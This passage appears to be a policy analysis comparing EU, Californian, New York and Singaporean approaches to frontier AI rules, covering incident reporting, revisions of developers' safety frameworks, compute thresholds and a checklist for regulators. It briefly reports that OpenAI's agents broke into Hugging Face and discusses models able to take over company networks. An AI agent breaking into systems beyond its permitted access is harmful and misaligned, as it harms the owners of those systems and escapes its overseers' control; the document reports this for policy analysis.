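The clearest gain from dedicated AI rules is in handling dangers that don't fall within any one sector, such as biological weapons. Every American frontier bill that CSIS compared covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and so does the EU's Code. Anthropic still decides when a model needs stricter safeguards against such uses, but the Commission can now ask for its evidence and, if the evidence is poor, evaluate the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model.

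Dedicated rules also make developers disclose some facts that only they hold, though less reliably than the deadlines suggest. Australia waited at least 63 days to hear about the Medicare intrusion, while New York's deadline is 72 hours. But the state laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage and build their reporting duties around severe harm, so an intrusion with minor direct effects might not count. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers that have signed the Code must report within five days.

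The EU's deadline did not help much in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission could not yet enforce the duties then. But in November it was still asking how many incidents there had been, so it had evidently not got a full picture from the reports.

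Banks and hospitals may learn nothing from these reports. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that developers must report serious incidents to the authorities but have no specific duty to warn the companies that build on their models. If a flaw in one model exposes forty banks, the AI Office may know before any of them. New York can pass on a warning more easily than Brussels because NYDFS both registers developers and supervises banks. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential reports between states.

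Dedicated rules have less effect on decisions to release a model. The Commission can restrict a model that its developer hosts, but a restriction can't recall copies once the developer has published the model's weights. California and New York cannot hold back a release at all. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and CSIS notes that none of the newer state bills include this requirement. These laws also wouldn't help a European bank that loses access to a model because of an American export order, because the EU, though it can punish a developer for selling an unsafe model, cannot make one supply a safe model against the orders of the developer's own government.

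### How developers revise their frameworks

All three laws rely heavily on documents that developers write about themselves. To study how developers revise such documents, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each commitment, Zhu checked whether the new version had changed it materially, for instance by narrowing its scope or turning "must" into "may", and whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would have learned of the change.

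Developers had published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which Zhu classed 140 as clearly announced. For another 134, the account mentioned the general area, such as safeguards, but not what had changed or in which direction. The remaining 118 (30%) did not appear in the accounts. The other four revisions were all by Elon Musk's company xAI, which published no account of them.

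Google DeepMind, for example, changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version referred to "substantially accelerating" progress and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version compared progress with "historical rates" and dropped the figure. In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened".

In 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%), developers weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. They also added 173 new commitments, so those 230 changes were a little under half of all changes. The same revision can therefore add some commitments to a framework and weaken others. Developers did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu cautions that this isn't evidence of intent, since changelog writers may just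 be proud of what they added.

One weakness of the study is that AI models did most of the coding under Zhu's rules, Zhu settled the disputes, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether an account described a change clearly or only in general terms. They agreed much more on whether it mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable. The study also has too little data to judge SB 53's effect. The accounts left 60% of changes unclear before the law took effect and 67% afterwards, but these figures come from only three revisions before and five after.

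Zhu recommends that developers list every material change to a commitment and whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the old text does much of this. Zhu traced only one revision that had a marked-up copy, from Anthropic. The copy showed all five material changes, including two that the company's written summaries had not clearly identified. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes. Legislators could require a marked-up copy for every revision, at almost no cost to the developer.

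A complete list of changes that require reassessment would not make a weak framework strong. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by copying existing commitments. The grades measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and the criteria are stricter than any AI law, so a low score doesn't prove that a developer is careless.

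Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the biggest decisions, such as pausing development. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Precise commitments expose a developer to more enforcement than promises to consider something, so the law may discourage the precision that would make it useful. Banks and other companies regulated by NYDFS also write their own risk assessments, but NYDFS fined EyeMed partly because its assessment was inadequate. It is less clear whether California could fine a developer that published a weak framework and followed it.

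### The dispute over the compute threshold

Critics of dedicated rules often start with the amount of computation used in training, because it determines which models the rules cover. Meyers and colleagues call the AI Act's computation threshold a significant departure from technology neutrality and doubt that it will remain a good guide to risk. They wrote for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft, which both have a stake in the rules. Their argument is still sound, because developers increasingly improve models in ways that need little extra computation.

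A model can escape the compute threshold through distillation, in which a large model helps to train a small one. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and distils it into a smaller one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model counts as part of the original. If a different company distils the same large model using 10^24 operations, its version falls below the threshold, although it may have inherited much of the large model's ability to do harm. The Commission can still designate that version as posing a systemic risk, but only if it notices the model.

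Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a better measure, because it doesn't refer to a particular technology and is harder to manipulate. But in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to little more than fifty organisations, so a threshold set in millions of users would have left out the model that worried central banks most. User numbers measure how many people a model could mislead or let down, but are a poor measure of how much damage one skilled user could do.

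Defenders of the compute threshold argue that developers can measure computation before anyone knows what a model can do, and that larger models have generally been more capable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advised legislators to provide for replacing the measure as well as updating the number.

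The defenders' claim that outsiders can verify the figure is harder to accept. CSIS reports that in May 2026 public estimates by the research group Epoch AI put only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Yet Chip Dispatch names Anthropic among the developers that must register in New York. Anyone relying on the public estimates would have thought Anthropic exempt. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders, signed by several campaign groups and researchers, that asks for the capacity to check developers' statements about compute and test results.

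The revenue test in the American laws creates another gap. A developer with revenue of $400 million is exempt from the main duties in California and New York, whatever its model can do. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

The amount of computation used in training probably works well enough for deciding which developers have to test their models. Any further requirements should depend on the test results. A model that takes over a realistic company network in testing should face the same requirements whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27.

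Critics also object to the cost of complying with several laws at once. If a developer's agent caused a serious cybersecurity breach that met every law's definition, the developer could have to report it within 72 hours in New York, five days in the EU and 15 days in California. The demands are similar, since transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports are central to the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, the last of which starts in 2027, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The duplication is annoying, but its cost is probably small compared with that of building a frontier model. Illinois also requires an evaluation by an outside party, a demanding duty that California and New York dropped.

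### AI with one task and AI with many

The best argument for treating general-purpose AI separately is that older rules assume a system has a specific task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this assumption matters in testing. A model that predicts whether a borrower will repay has a clear target, a limited range of inputs and known outcomes to compare with its predictions. Another tester can run the same data and get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single target, and people may use it for purposes that no tester considered.

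The AI Act's rule on "substantial modification" of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, depends on the same assumption. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The changed system then needs a new assessment, although the provider need not repeat tests on parts the change did not affect. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. The high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

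CERRE tests the rule on a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer starts using the software to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos, the change is very probably substantial. Smaller changes, such as retraining the software on the last year's applications or lowering the score needed for an interview, are harder to classify. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, whether the change is substantial depends mainly on whether the original assessment allowed for it. A provider can therefore reduce later work by assessing a wide range of changes at the start, much as a device maker does with an FDA-approved plan.

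The rule can also miss a risk that comes from how systems interact. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system uses the first one's score to set its alarm threshold. The maker of the first system recalibrates it in a way its assessment allowed, and the scores for elderly patients become more accurate. The alarms may now work worse, because the second system's maker tested it with the old scores. Neither maker has made a substantial modification, and only the hospital can see both systems.

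A general-purpose assistant doesn't fit the rule at all, because nobody has assessed it for a particular purpose, so there is no baseline to compare it with. Suppose a company gives every employee such an assistant, and the personnel department starts asking it to compare job candidates. CERRE finds it unclear at what point the company has turned the assistant into a high-risk hiring system. Supporters of dedicated rules can fairly reply that the model's developer therefore needs duties of its own, since its customers will always be using the model for something new.

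Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that rules aimed at a general-purpose model can only address technical features that all its uses share, such as its size, and so tend to be broad but shallow. They recommend regulating uses and effects instead, and looking for constraints elsewhere in the chain of events that leads to harm. This makes sense for hiring, lending and medical advice, where an identifiable organisation uses the model and existing law can hold it responsible. It helps much less when the user is a criminal in another country, because the use is already illegal and the criminal won't comply with a requirement to assess risks.

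### Guidance from a sector regulator

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has proposed something between the two. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines that name AI, including generative AI and AI agents, but apply only to the financial firms it already supervises. A firm would keep an inventory of where it uses AI and rate how much each use matters, considering the possible impact, the AI's complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The uses that matter most would get stronger controls, including testing, monitoring and a process for managing changes.

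A general duty to reassess does not ensure that a bank knows which outside models its systems use, but an inventory would. If the bank has recorded that its fraud software runs on a particular model, it knows which supplier to ask when a new version comes out. The risk rating also lets the bank decide in advance which changes need a full reassessment and which need only a note. MAS can revise its guidelines without going to parliament because they are not a statute. It proposed to apply them to generative AI, whereas American banking agencies left generative AI out of their model risk guidance.

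The weakness of this approach is that firms find it easier to adopt an AI policy than to review their systems regularly. Many of the British firms surveyed in July had a policy but reported no periodic reviews. A Singaporean supervisor would have to check that firms kept their inventories up to date. The guidelines also don't apply to developers, so a bank with a complete inventory would still know nothing about a model that only its attackers use.

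### Five questions for choosing the rule

A legislator or supervisor can use these questions to decide whether a duty to reassess is enough for a particular risk.

1. Does a supervised firm make the change, or can it refuse the change? If so, there is somebody for the duty to bind.
2. Can that firm get the facts it needs to judge the risk, including facts held by its suppliers?
3. If every supervised firm reassessed well and fixed what it found, would the remaining harm be tolerable?
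4. Could an existing regulator step in before most of the harm happened?
5. If the answer to any of these is no, could somebody outside the developer check whether it was obeying a new rule?

A "no" to any of the first four questions shows what a dedicated rule would have to do. The last question tests the new rule itself, because a duty that nobody can verify may produce only paperwork.

Suppose a bank in the euro area replaces its old credit-scoring formula with a system built on a rented general-purpose model. The bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month, 1,000 of them from people under 25. After the switch, the approval rate for these young applicants falls from 60% to 52%, while overall accuracy improves.

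The bank chose the change and can reverse it. It also has most of the facts. Its records show 80 more refusals of young applicants a month, and within a year or two it will know how many of the loans it made went bad. It won't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, but a bank using the old formula had the same problem. If the bank corrects the system, it protects most later applicants and can reopen the refused cases. Its supervisor can examine the lending data and order the bank to fix the system or stop using it.

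A duty to reassess is therefore nearly enough here, and MAS-style guidance would help the bank carry it out. The bank's weak point is its supplier. If the developer replaces the rented model in August without notice, the bank may first find out from its refusal figures in September. The contract terms that help device makers, which require notice and continued access to the old version, would address this more easily than a new statute. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover credit scoring, and they usefully require somebody to assess the system before it scores the first applicant. But these rules apply because of how the AI is used, as Wang and colleagues recommend, regardless of how much computation went into the model.

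Suppose a developer that sells nothing to banks plans to publish the weights of a model that can take over a well-protected company network for a few hundred dollars.

Supervised firms don't make this change and can't refuse it. Before the release, the developer has the facts. Afterwards, both firms and criminals can test the model. Even if every bank reassessed its risks on the day of the release, many would need weeks to repair their systems, and a hospital or a small town's water company might need much longer. The bank supervisor can order banks to hurry but can't ask the developer to wait. The answers to the first four questions are no, so this risk needs a rule that binds the developer.

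Outsiders could check compliance with such a rule by running the model on a simulated network, as AISI already does, and seeing whether it takes over the network. A developer's statement that its model is safe, by contrast, is hard to verify.

The rules now in force would help but would not be enough. The EU's come closest, because a developer that signed the Code must explain to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable, and the Commission can restrict the model, although a restriction does little once people have downloaded the weights. California's rules would require a public report at about the time of the model's release. New York's would require a report within 72 hours of an incident, which would come after the attack. The federal order would help if the developer volunteered.

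A better rule would be triggered by a test result. A developer whose model outperformed every publicly available model on an agreed network test would have to notify a government testing body perhaps 30 days before release. The notice period would be longer if the developer planned to publish the weights, since nobody can undo that. The testing body could then warn the operators of critical systems. The wait would also delay defenders' access to the model by a month, so the rule should let the developer give them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The notice period should have a review date, or it will become another fixed number like the energy industry's 35 days.

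A developer in a country without such a rule could publish the same model without notice, and banks would again learn of it from the announcement. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI in November, after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects an agreement to take time.
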